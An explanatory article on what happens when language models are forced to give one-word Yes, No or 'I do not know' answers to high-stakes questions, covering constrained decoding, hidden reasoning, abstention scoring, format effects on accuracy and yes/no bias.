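# Forcing single-word answers from language models on high-stakes questions: effects of format constraints and the option to say "I do not know"

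## What does it mean to force a one-word answer from a language model?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally answers a question in sentences, with reasons and reservations, but users and software developers often want a much shorter answer. A program that checks prescriptions might send a model this request: "A patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Can she safely take ibuprofen for a week? Answer only Yes, No or I do not know. Do not explain." This request uses a single-word format, in which the whole visible reply must be one of a few permitted answers. "I do not know" counts as a single-word answer here, although it is four words long. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), an evaluation of models in long conversations, uses nearly the same wording: "Answer YES, NO or 'I don't know' to this question".

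The request combines three restrictions with an option to decline. It fixes the set of answers, so the model cannot reply "only at a low dose". It requires a short answer. It also rules out visible reasoning, called chain of thought, in which the model writes out steps before its answer. The model may still abstain by answering "I do not know". Without that option, the format is a forced choice, and the model has to pick Yes or No whatever its chances of being right.

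Each restriction can occur without the others. A request for a one-sentence answer limits length but leaves the wording open. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes a sample format with one field for reasoning steps and another for the final answer, so a rigid format can still allow reasoning. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested multiple-choice prompts with no option to abstain, both with and without reasoning before the answer. If accuracy falls after a developer replaces free text with the warfarin prompt, any of the four restrictions could be the cause, and the fix depends on which one it is.

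"I do not know" can also mean several things. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and gives three reasons for it: nobody could answer the question as posed, the model's confidence is too low, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. In reply to the warfarin question, "I do not know" could mean that the question omits the dose, that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its training discourages medical advice. If the model is not allowed to explain its answer, the user cannot tell which.

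### Why people use the format, and when the stakes are high

Most reasons for forcing a one-word answer are practical. A program that must either release a prescription or hold it can act on "No" more easily than on three paragraphs. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, says that the lack of an enforced format can lead to replies that software cannot parse, missing fields and repeated requests. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* adds that enforcement stops a model from inventing an option outside the list and spares developers "strongly worded prompts". Short replies also arrive sooner and cost less, because a model generates text piece by piece.

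Some users want less hedging, and strict formats seem to reduce it. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models survey questions on public issues, using instructions of varying strictness. The models generally refused less often as the instructions became stricter, and five of the six refused most often under the loosest wording. Those models are now old, and a drop in refusals doesn't show that the extra answers are good.

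A question is high-stakes here when a wrong answer has serious consequences. Şenol names healthcare, law, finance and public administration as settings where a model that openly declines may help more than one that answers confidently without good grounds, since a person can then look at the case. He compares this to a physician referring a patient to a specialist. One kind of error may also be more serious than the other. Wrongly approving a combination of two drugs may lead to internal bleeding, while wrongly rejecting a safe combination may only mean that the patient has to take a different painkiller. An accuracy score counts each as one mistake, but a sensible rule for abstaining has to account for the difference.

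### From probabilities to a word

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell(v))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell(w))}$$

Here ℓ(v) is the score of token v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The token probability of "Yes" is p("Yes") at the point where the answer begins.

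OpenAI's tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) shows the probabilities behind a one-word answer. It prompts a small model to sort the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" into one of four categories and to return only the category's name. The model gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%, but its reply shows only the word "Art".

Developers can impose a single-word format on this process in three ways.

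One way to force a one-word answer is by instruction. The prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so "Answer only Yes, No or I do not know" makes the permitted words more probable. Other words remain possible, and compliance varies widely. In *Clustering Zero-Shot Uncertainty Estimations to Assess LLM Response Accuracy for Yes/No Q&A*, Franck, Vennos and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for a confidence between 0 and 1 along with each answer. The last line of the reply was a number in 92.6% of cases for GPT-4 but only 75.5% for GPT-4o. In Şenol's tests of eleven models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, 8,936 of 8,987 forced-choice replies (99.43%) contained exactly one option label. The gap is probably due in part to the task, since a label alone is easier to supply than a label and a number. Şenol scored the 51 malformed replies as wrong, so a reported error rate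 can include failures of format as well as failures of knowledge.

**By constrained decoding.** Here software blocks every output except the permitted ones. Before softmax, it sets the score of each token outside the permitted set A to minus infinity. Those tokens end up with probability zero, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion until they again sum to one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the result, for a token v in A, as

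$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell(v))}{\sum_{w \in A} \exp(\ell(w))}$$

This is easy to set up. In vLLM, a program for running language models, a developer passes a list such as "positive" and "negative" in a setting named "guided_choice", as vLLM's *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs* shows. When OpenAI introduced its version in 2024, training alone had brought a new GPT-4o model to 93% on the company's test of complex formats, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%. OpenAI also warned that a correctly formatted reply can still contain wrong information. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantee concerns what the software can emit, "not what the model prefers".

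An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the model's first-token probabilities for the warfarin question are 30% for "Yes", 20% for "No", 10% for "I" and 40% for openings such as "That depends". Blocking everything but the permitted answers raises the first three to 50%, 33% and 17%, and the result no longer shows the 40% probability of a qualified answer.

"I do not know" adds a complication because it is several tokens long and shares its first token with sentences like "I would advise against it". If only a fifth of the probability on "I" belonged to "I do not know", and the model would have stopped after "Yes" or "No", the true probabilities among the three complete answers would be about 58%, 38% and 4%. Random sampling under constrained decoding would therefore produce an abstention about four times too often. *Attention Meets Reachability* states that blocking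 tokens one at a time does not, in general, give the model's own distribution over the permitted answers. A developer can avoid this distortion by using labels whose first tokens differ and have no other natural continuation.

An evaluator can also get a one-word answer by comparing the probabilities the model gives the permitted words at the first position of its reply and taking the most probable. The probabilities keep information that a single word discards, but the most probable word may not match what the model would have written. Wang and colleagues compared first-token choices with written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, they differed on 9.0%. Chat models often open with a word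 like "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the first token then reveals little about the answer.

Another obstacle is that token probabilities are not always available. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes a setting that returns probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each step. But the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* records that developers using OpenAI's models have received an error message saying token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

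Franck and colleagues avoided both problems. They let GPT-4 answer freely and had a separate classification model assign probabilities to "Yes", "No" and "I don't know" based on its reply. For the question of whether Sanskrit is the first language in the world, the probabilities were 41%, 34% and 25%. The correct answer was "No", so the most probable label was wrong, and a one-word reply would not have shown how close the probabilities were.

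### A ban on explanation is not a ban on reasoning

The instruction "Do not explain" applies to the reply, but many current systems are reasoning models, which generate reasoning before the reply and do not show it as part of the answer. *What is reasoning*, a developer's blog post, uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS to show that this reasoning is ordinary text, which the model writes after a special marker and software then routes into a separate stream. According to OpenAI, the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so a bare "No" may follow many pages of unseen working. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a model without this stage as having "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through".

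Enforcing a format on the reply does not have to interfere with the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic applies the developer's format to the text block of the response, and the reasoning comes before it in separate blocks.

Whether a model reasons before a one-word answer depends on the model and its settings. As of November 2026, developers cannot switch reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to do so. Developers can switch it off in other recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic notes that even when reasoning is switched on, Claude may skip it for a simple request. A model might treat a yes-or-no question about two drugs as simple because it is short.

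Developers have a motive to remove hidden reasoning where they can, because reasoning tokens take time and cost money even when nobody sees them, which cancels much of the benefit of a short reply. OpenAI recommends the no-reasoning setting for tasks where speed is critical, and gives classification as a common use. A one-word verdict on a prescription is a classification task, so a developer who follows this advice may remove the reasoning along with the explanation. The same prompt can therefore impose quite different conditions on two models. Results from older models, which had no room to reason when explanations were banned, may not carry over to newer ones.

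### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model is asked ten yes-or-no questions and may answer "I do not know." It gets six right and two wrong, and abstains on two. Suppose it is then required to answer yes or no to those two, and guesses one correctly.

| | Abstention offered | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Abstained | 2 | 0 |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 75% | 70% |
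| Overall accuracy | 60% | 70% |

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, (C + W)/N. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are correct, C/(C + W), here six out of eight. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, C/N, here six out of ten.

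Which format did better depends on the score. The forced choice has higher overall accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as an error. Allowing abstention gives a lower share of wrong answers, 20% against 30%. Subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones gives four in both cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that any single score over all the questions has to give an abstention some value. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers counts it as a correct one, and the subtraction puts it midway between.

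Accuracy on answered questions avoids that choice but is easy to inflate. A model that correctly answered one easy question and declined nine would score 100%. If it declined all ten, its accuracy would be undefined, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes the same problem with the error rate among answers. Researchers therefore report accuracy together with coverage. The practice comes from selective prediction, the study of systems that answer only when they are likely enough to be right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the field to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case.

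Calibration is the match between confidence and results. Suppose the model attached 80% confidence to five of its eight answers and four of those five were right, which is a perfect match. It attached 90% confidence to the other three, and two (67%) were right. This suggests overconfidence, although three answers are far too few to establish it. Calibration applies to both token probabilities and stated confidence, which is a probability the model gives in words. Neither is calibrated automatically. In OpenAI's tutorial, a model had to say in one word, "True" or "False", whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question fully. When the article only partly covered a question, the model wrongly answered "True" with a token probability of 99.59%.

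## Does banning the explanation make the answer less accurate?

Banning the explanation can make an answer less accurate, because a language model does part of its reasoning by writing. If the model also cannot reason before it replies, it does much worse on questions that take several steps but only slightly worse on simple recall. If it can still reason in hidden text first, accuracy in published tests drops by about three percentage points at most, and some models do slightly better.

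### One pass through the network

A model computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. This limits how many operations can follow one another before the model produces a token. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later passes can use the result of any step the model has written out.

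Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives an example of a two-step question: which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died? A model that may write out its steps can begin with "Tesla died at 86". With 86 now in the text, it only has to find the name of element 86, which is radon. A model that must answer at once has to do both lookups in a single pass. Its earlier layers have to get from "Tesla" to 86, and its later layers from 86 to radon, without 86 appearing in the text. If the model finds the age in too late a layer, too few layers remain to find the element.

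Research on the inner workings of language models suggests that they are prone to errors between the first lookup and the second. As *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts, even when a model retrieves the linking fact correctly, its higher layers often fail to use it. A model can therefore have learned both facts and still answer incorrectly when a question combines them.

There is also a mathematical limit. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model with a finite set of possible outputs and no reasoning tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input becomes. A single-word format without hidden reasoning fits that description. But the proof concerns what happens as problems grow. It doesn't rule out a correct answer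 to any particular question about two drugs, and only measurements can show where the limit lies in practice.

### What models can do without writing anything down

Greenblatt built questions from facts such as ages at death, atomic numbers and Nobel Prize winners, and required models to answer immediately. Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two-step questions correct | Three-step questions correct |
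|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models are clearly better than GPT-4 at answering without an explanation, though Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Greenblatt got the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions in the text at which to compute, and the strongest models can apparently use the extra computation. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 46% on two-step questions and Opus 4 from 31% to 17%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much, so a developer who needs an immediate answer can try that. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch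 off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to write the start of its reply and count any response that came with reasoning as wrong, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning off. One of its benchmarks chains facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The paper used a chained question only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. Even so, three leading models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered only 37–64% of two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more facts.

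The same three models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. They correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact questions, although the prompt also contained 16 irrelevant chains. The developer of a prescription checker could therefore paste the reference entries for both drugs into the prompt, so that the model has to combine the facts but not recall them.

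Giving a model the facts isn't always enough for it to answer accurately. In their other benchmark, Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 points and asked them, as a yes-or-no question, whether one point was exactly a certain number of steps from another. Accuracy was 93–100% at one step and 49–56% at three, close to chance. The yes-or-no format makes this failure easy to miss, because a model that is guessing will still be right about half the time.

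Smaller models can fail much sooner. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The test question gave three people's birth years, said who else was born in the same year as each, and then asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models reached about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text were added to the question.

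None of these figures covers the strongest closed models of late 2026. This kind of test is hard to run on those models when developers cannot turn off the reasoning.

### An explanation after the answer comes too late

A user who wants both a clear verdict and reasons might ask for the single word first and the explanation afterwards. In an ordinary language model, the explanation cannot improve the verdict, because the model writes the word before working out the reasons. The explanation may still help a reader who notices that the two don't match.

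Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, describes such a mismatch. In the test question, someone who wants their car washed asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Driving is the right choice, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that made the model describe the situation and the task before recommending anything, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without hidden reasoning was right in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a follow-up. Jo then put the same instruction inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. That prompt also tells the model to "lead with specifics". The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

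The experiment used one question, and the long and short prompts differed in many ways besides the order of the answer and the reasons. It shows that a model can commit to an answer too early, but not how often this happens.

Diffusion language models fill in the words of a reply in varying order instead of from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that such a model can settle on its final answer before finishing the reasoning printed above it. When the reply had a marked place for the answer, making the model fill that place later improved accuracy in all three models tested. Accuracy therefore depends on when the model settles on the answer, which may not match where the answer appears on the page.

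Reasoning first can also do harm, because anything wrong or irrelevant the model writes becomes input for its answer. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that checks statements about images. Putting the answer before the justification cut a 7-billion-parameter model's error score from 0.092 to 0.050, which the paper attributes to reasoning about a wrong option no longer influencing the choice. With another model, 3.2% of reason-first replies ran out of space before giving an answer. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, found that only larger models could reliably benefit from giving reasons first. Asking a small image-reading model for reasons first may therefore be a mistake.

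### Which questions need the steps

Written reasoning helps far more with some kinds of question than with others. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that ask for an immediate answer. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

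Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions that take several steps don't necessarily benefit either. They found no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts.

An instruction to "Answer only Yes or No" can therefore affect two medical questions very differently, even if they look equally short to the developer who writes it. Whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen is mostly a matter of knowledge, and many texts discuss that pair of drugs directly, so a model may find the answer in one step. Other questions require arithmetic, such as whether a 10 ml dose of a syrup is within the limit for a 14 kg child. If the limit is 15 mg per kg and the syrup contains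 120 mg in 5 ml, the model has to work out that the limit is 210 mg and the dose is 240 mg before it can answer "No".

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking," which is very close to the single-word format. They compared it with "Think step by step" on 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. Among models without built-in reasoning, thinking step by step raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, though the last gain was too small to rule out chance. Many of these models also wrote out some steps when the prompt didn't mention reasoning, so a ban removes steps they would otherwise have written.

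In the repeated trials, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points when the model reasoned step by step. Written reasoning can differ from run to run, and it sometimes leads to errors on questions the model would otherwise get right. A hospital that needs the same answer to the same question every time would have to weigh this drop against the higher average that reasoning gives.

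### Does a strict format do damage of its own?

Prompts that ban explanation often also require a strict output format, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether the format itself lowers accuracy. Most of the dispute concerns JSON, a standard data format that puts each piece of information in a labelled field.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that language models reasoned significantly worse when their replies had to follow a format than when they could reply freely. Stricter formats generally caused larger declines. Classification was different, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of simulated patient cases for diagnosis. *Let Me Speak Freely?* suggests that restricting the possible answers reduced errors in choosing among them.

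Kurt's *Say What You Mean* is a rebuttal from .txt, a company that makes structured-output software and so has a commercial interest in the result. Kurt pointed out that the formatted and unformatted tests had used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON or listed the fields to fill in. Kurt reran three tasks with better prompts on the same small model, Llama 3 8B. Structured output scored higher on all three: 78% to 77% on school mathematics, 77% to 73% on joining the last letters of four names, and 44% to 41% on keeping track of shuffled objects.

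These leads are small. On the 150 last-letter questions, a four-point difference is six answers. The complaint about the prompts is stronger, because anyone can check it in the published data. But Kurt's JSON format had a field for up to 250 characters of reasoning before the answer, so his results support structured output but don't show that a model can answer as accurately without reasoning.

Later studies tried to separate the possible causes. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested constrained decoding on 11 models. Base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, often improved. Models trained to follow instructions frequently got worse at tasks that required writing text but stayed stable on classification. Schall and de Melo attribute the decline to the constraint pushing a model away from its natural phrasing and towards wording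 to which it gives lower probability.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions around it. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Simple comparisons of scores gave inconsistent results, but the causal analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This suggests that some earlier differences came from the wording of the prompts, though it doesn't rule out small effects and mainly concerns one model. Wording can matter a great deal. Long, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, found that ChatGPT's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points across different ways of marking off an answer.

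Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing, in free text and in four formats. For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and blocking invalid tokens lowered it by 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy from the request, and some of their scores rose.

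The formats in this experiment kept a reasoning field, but models tended to write less in it. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free ones, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Among the replies whose length changed most, whether shorter or longer, more than 40% of the answers that had been correct in free text became wrong. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when software enforced XML, and the model wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

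Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement cannot hurt if everything else stays the same. Let Y\* be the correct answer, made up of T tokens, and let P(Y\*) be the probability that the model produces it when nothing is blocked. Let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step of that answer. Blocking the other tokens divides the probability at each step by Z, so the new probability of the correct answer is

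$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*)$$

Z is never greater than one, so the probability of a correct answer cannot fall. In the paper's tests of open models with matched prompts, constrained decoding matched or beat free output. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the last-letter task rose from 86.8% to 89.9% when software constrained only the final answer.

The proof applies to a one-word answer only if the correct answer is on the permitted list and the model's reasoning is the same with and without the constraint. It doesn't cover a question whose correct answer is "only at a low dose", or a format that makes the model reason less.

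Accuracy also counts only correct answers, so it can rise even as dangerous errors become more common. In the invented warfarin example from the previous section, the model answered "Yes" 30% of the time and "No" 20%, and blocking other openings raised these to 50% and 33%. If "No" is correct, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and the risk of a dangerous "Yes" rose by 20.

Enforcement can still lower accuracy substantially. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that the request causes most of the loss. The two studies used different models and perhaps different software, so a developer has to test the particular model with and without enforcement.

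Giving a one-word verdict is a classification task, and strict formats have mostly been harmless or helpful in classification. The format itself is therefore unlikely to be the main source of error in a "Yes" or "No" reply. The missing reasoning steps are a more likely cause.

### Brevity and false statements

A demand for a short answer might also cause factual errors, because correcting a mistaken question takes more words than answering it. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) at Giskard, an AI testing company, examined this in *Phare* with 17 models in English, French and Spanish. They took false stories, many from satirical websites, and asked questions that treated them as true, such as which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a certain party won the elections. Some prompts contained neutral instructions, and others contained a demand such as "Answer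 the question briefly".

Asking for brief answers significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 tested models, by up to 20%. Three other language models judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample of about 100. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist misinformation better.

Yes-or-no questions partly avoid this problem, because "No" is enough to reject a false claim. They don't avoid it when the false belief is built into the question. Suppose someone asks, "Is a five-day course of antibiotics enough to cure her flu?" "Yes" is false. "No" is true, because antibiotics don't work against flu, but a reader could easily conclude that she needs a longer course. A helpful reply has to correct the assumption, which a one-word answer can't do.

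Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that limiting large models to 50 words on math problems and 10 on reading questions raised their accuracy by 26.3 points. Hakim believes long replies gave these models more chances to make mistakes. But he tested the limits on only 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because large models did worse on them than small ones. Almost any change to the prompt might appear to help on problems chosen because large models did poorly with the original one.

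The same experiment supports a distinction between limiting a response to fifty words, which leaves room for a short calculation, and banning reasoning, as a single-word limit does. When Hakim required the final answer alone, accuracy declined for large and small models alike. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

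### How much of the loss remains with hidden reasoning?

A model with hidden reasoning can still write out the steps that the format bans from its reply, so most of the loss in accuracy should disappear. The closest test is by Meincke and colleagues, who compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in models that also have hidden reasoning. With explanation banned, o3-mini scored 2.9 points lower and o4-mini 3.1 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.3 points higher.

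Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern for output formats. With hidden reasoning off, the average effect of a format on an open-weight model ranged from an 11-point loss to a 3-point gain, depending on the task. With hidden reasoning on in both conditions, the effect ranged from a 3-point loss to an 8-point gain, and it was at most 3 points in either direction in 16 of 18 model-task combinations. Yuan and colleagues likewise found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 less sensitive to format changes than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

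The remaining loss in these tests is therefore at most about three points, and it may be zero. The tests used science, mathematics and logic questions, and models that are now at least a year old. No test here combined hidden reasoning with a choice of Yes, No or "I do not know" on medical, legal or financial questions.

A developer whose model has no hidden reasoning can get much of the same benefit by letting the model answer freely, then using a second call to put that answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, which removes part of the saving from a one-word answer.

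Hidden reasoning helps only if the model can finish it. In an early run described in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a Qwen model scored an implausible 27.2% because a limit had cut its reasoning short. A developer who expects a one-word answer may set a very low output limit, which can cause the same failure if reasoning tokens count toward that limit.

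## Do fixed options change which answer the model gives?

Fixed options can change a model's answer without changing its underlying knowledge. Many models are biased towards "Yes" or "No" whatever the question, and for some this bias is strongest on subjects about which they have little information. A fixed list also excludes advice such as "see a doctor today, and go to hospital at once if it gets worse", so the model has to choose an option that is more or less urgent than that advice. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how far this explained why a medical chatbot had apparently missed half of the emergencies in a test.

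### A preference for one word

People tend to answer "Yes" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the truth, perhaps because they want to agree with the person asking. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, examined whether language models do the same. They tested 16 open models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo) on two sets of simple questions. One set covered general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context first: "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" The correct answer was "Yes" for half of each set. They measured a model's lean as

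$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{Yes answers} - \text{No answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The score is +1 for a model that always answers "Yes", −1 for one that always answers "No", and about zero for a model that favors neither answer.

Models in the same family leaned towards the same answer when given the same set of questions and the same prompt, but changing either could reverse the lean. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "Yes" on general knowledge questions, while MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "No" on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples changed MPT's lean on general knowledge from "Yes" to "No". Models trained to follow instructions leaned less, on average, than their base versions. Developers therefore can't assume that a lean measured on one set of questions with one prompt will hold for others.

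Bhatt and Ivanova also tried two ways to correct the lean using token probabilities. In one, they measured how much the model favored each word before it was given any question, then subtracted that preference. In three of four test conditions, this overshot and left the models leaning the other way on average, and accuracy fell by as much as 13% of its original value.

The better correction used practice questions from the same set. For a question Q, let

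$$s(Q) = \log p(\text{Yes} \mid Q) - \log p(\text{No} \mid Q)$$

so that s is positive when the model favors "Yes". The correction takes the average of s over the practice questions, subtracts it from s for the new question, and answers "Yes" only if the result is still positive. Suppose the average is 0.8 and a new question scores 0.5. The uncorrected answer is "Yes". The corrected score is −0.3, so the answer becomes "No", because the model favored "Yes" less than it usually does. This removed nearly all of the bias and raised average accuracy by 1.4% to 7.2% of its original value.

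The method relies on half of the practice questions having "Yes" as the correct answer. If 95% of the prescriptions a pharmacy checks are safe, a good model should favor "Yes" on average, and correcting that preference would turn some right answers into wrong ones. The developer would need a balanced practice set with known answers and access to token probabilities, which some providers don't supply.

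### Saying "No" for lack of knowledge

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied how models answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on seven sets of questions. For each model, they first sorted the questions into those it could answer correctly, those it got wrong, and those for which it lacked the knowledge. They then asked every question in two forms. One required the word "Yes" or "No", and the other offered two fuller options with the same meanings, so the model could reject a claim without writing "No".

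For each form, they calculated

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy when No is correct} - \text{accuracy when Yes is correct}$$

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards "No". Their negative bias score is half the difference between the two forms:

$$\text{negative bias score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes-no}} - \Delta_{\text{options}}\right)$$

When GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer a question, Δ was 27 percentage points in the yes-no form and −16 points with the fuller options, which gives a score of about 0.21. The model was therefore much more likely to reject a claim when it could do so by writing "No". On questions it could answer, its Δ in the yes-no form was close to zero. When models lacked the knowledge, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven sets. Song and colleagues conclude that models use "No" as a shortcut when they don't know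 the answer.

Their detailed results show exceptions, including one that matters for medical use. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, GPT-4o leaned towards "Yes" by 23 points and Mistral by 65 when they lacked the knowledge, while Qwen leaned towards "No" by 74. Each model's figure is based on only 100 to 180 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A hospital that assumed its model would answer "No" when it lacked the knowledge could be badly wrong.

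Letting models abstain mostly reduced their lean toward "No". When the prompt allowed the reply "Unanswerable", GPT-4o's 27-point gap fell to about zero and Qwen's fell from 83 points to −3. In every group of questions, models switched to abstaining on a larger share of their "No" answers than of their "Yes" answers. Some of the answers they gave up were correct: among questions that Qwen had the knowledge to answer, it abstained on 60% of those it had previously answered with a correct "No", while GPT-4o did so on 7%.

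Visible reasoning raised the negative bias score in most cases. On questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer, the gap grew from 27 to 42 points for GPT-4o and from 6 to 33 for Mistral. In one example, GPT-4o was asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, and it correctly answered "Yes" when it had to reply at once. When it reasoned first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, wrote that there was no widely available information that he had attended, and treated that lack of evidence as a reason to change its answer to "No".

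The effect of reasoning is less general than the score suggests. With reasoning, Qwen's lean towards "No" in the yes-no form fell slightly, from 83 to 79 points. Its score rose only because reasoning removed its lean in the other form. None of the four models had hidden reasoning, so these results don't show whether it has the same effect.

Song and colleagues kept the question but added the options "(A) Yes (B) No" so the model could answer by letter. For every model except Mistral, this reduced the lean toward one answer and improved overall performance in most cases. A developer can add the options in one line of the prompt, and software can convert the letter back into a word.

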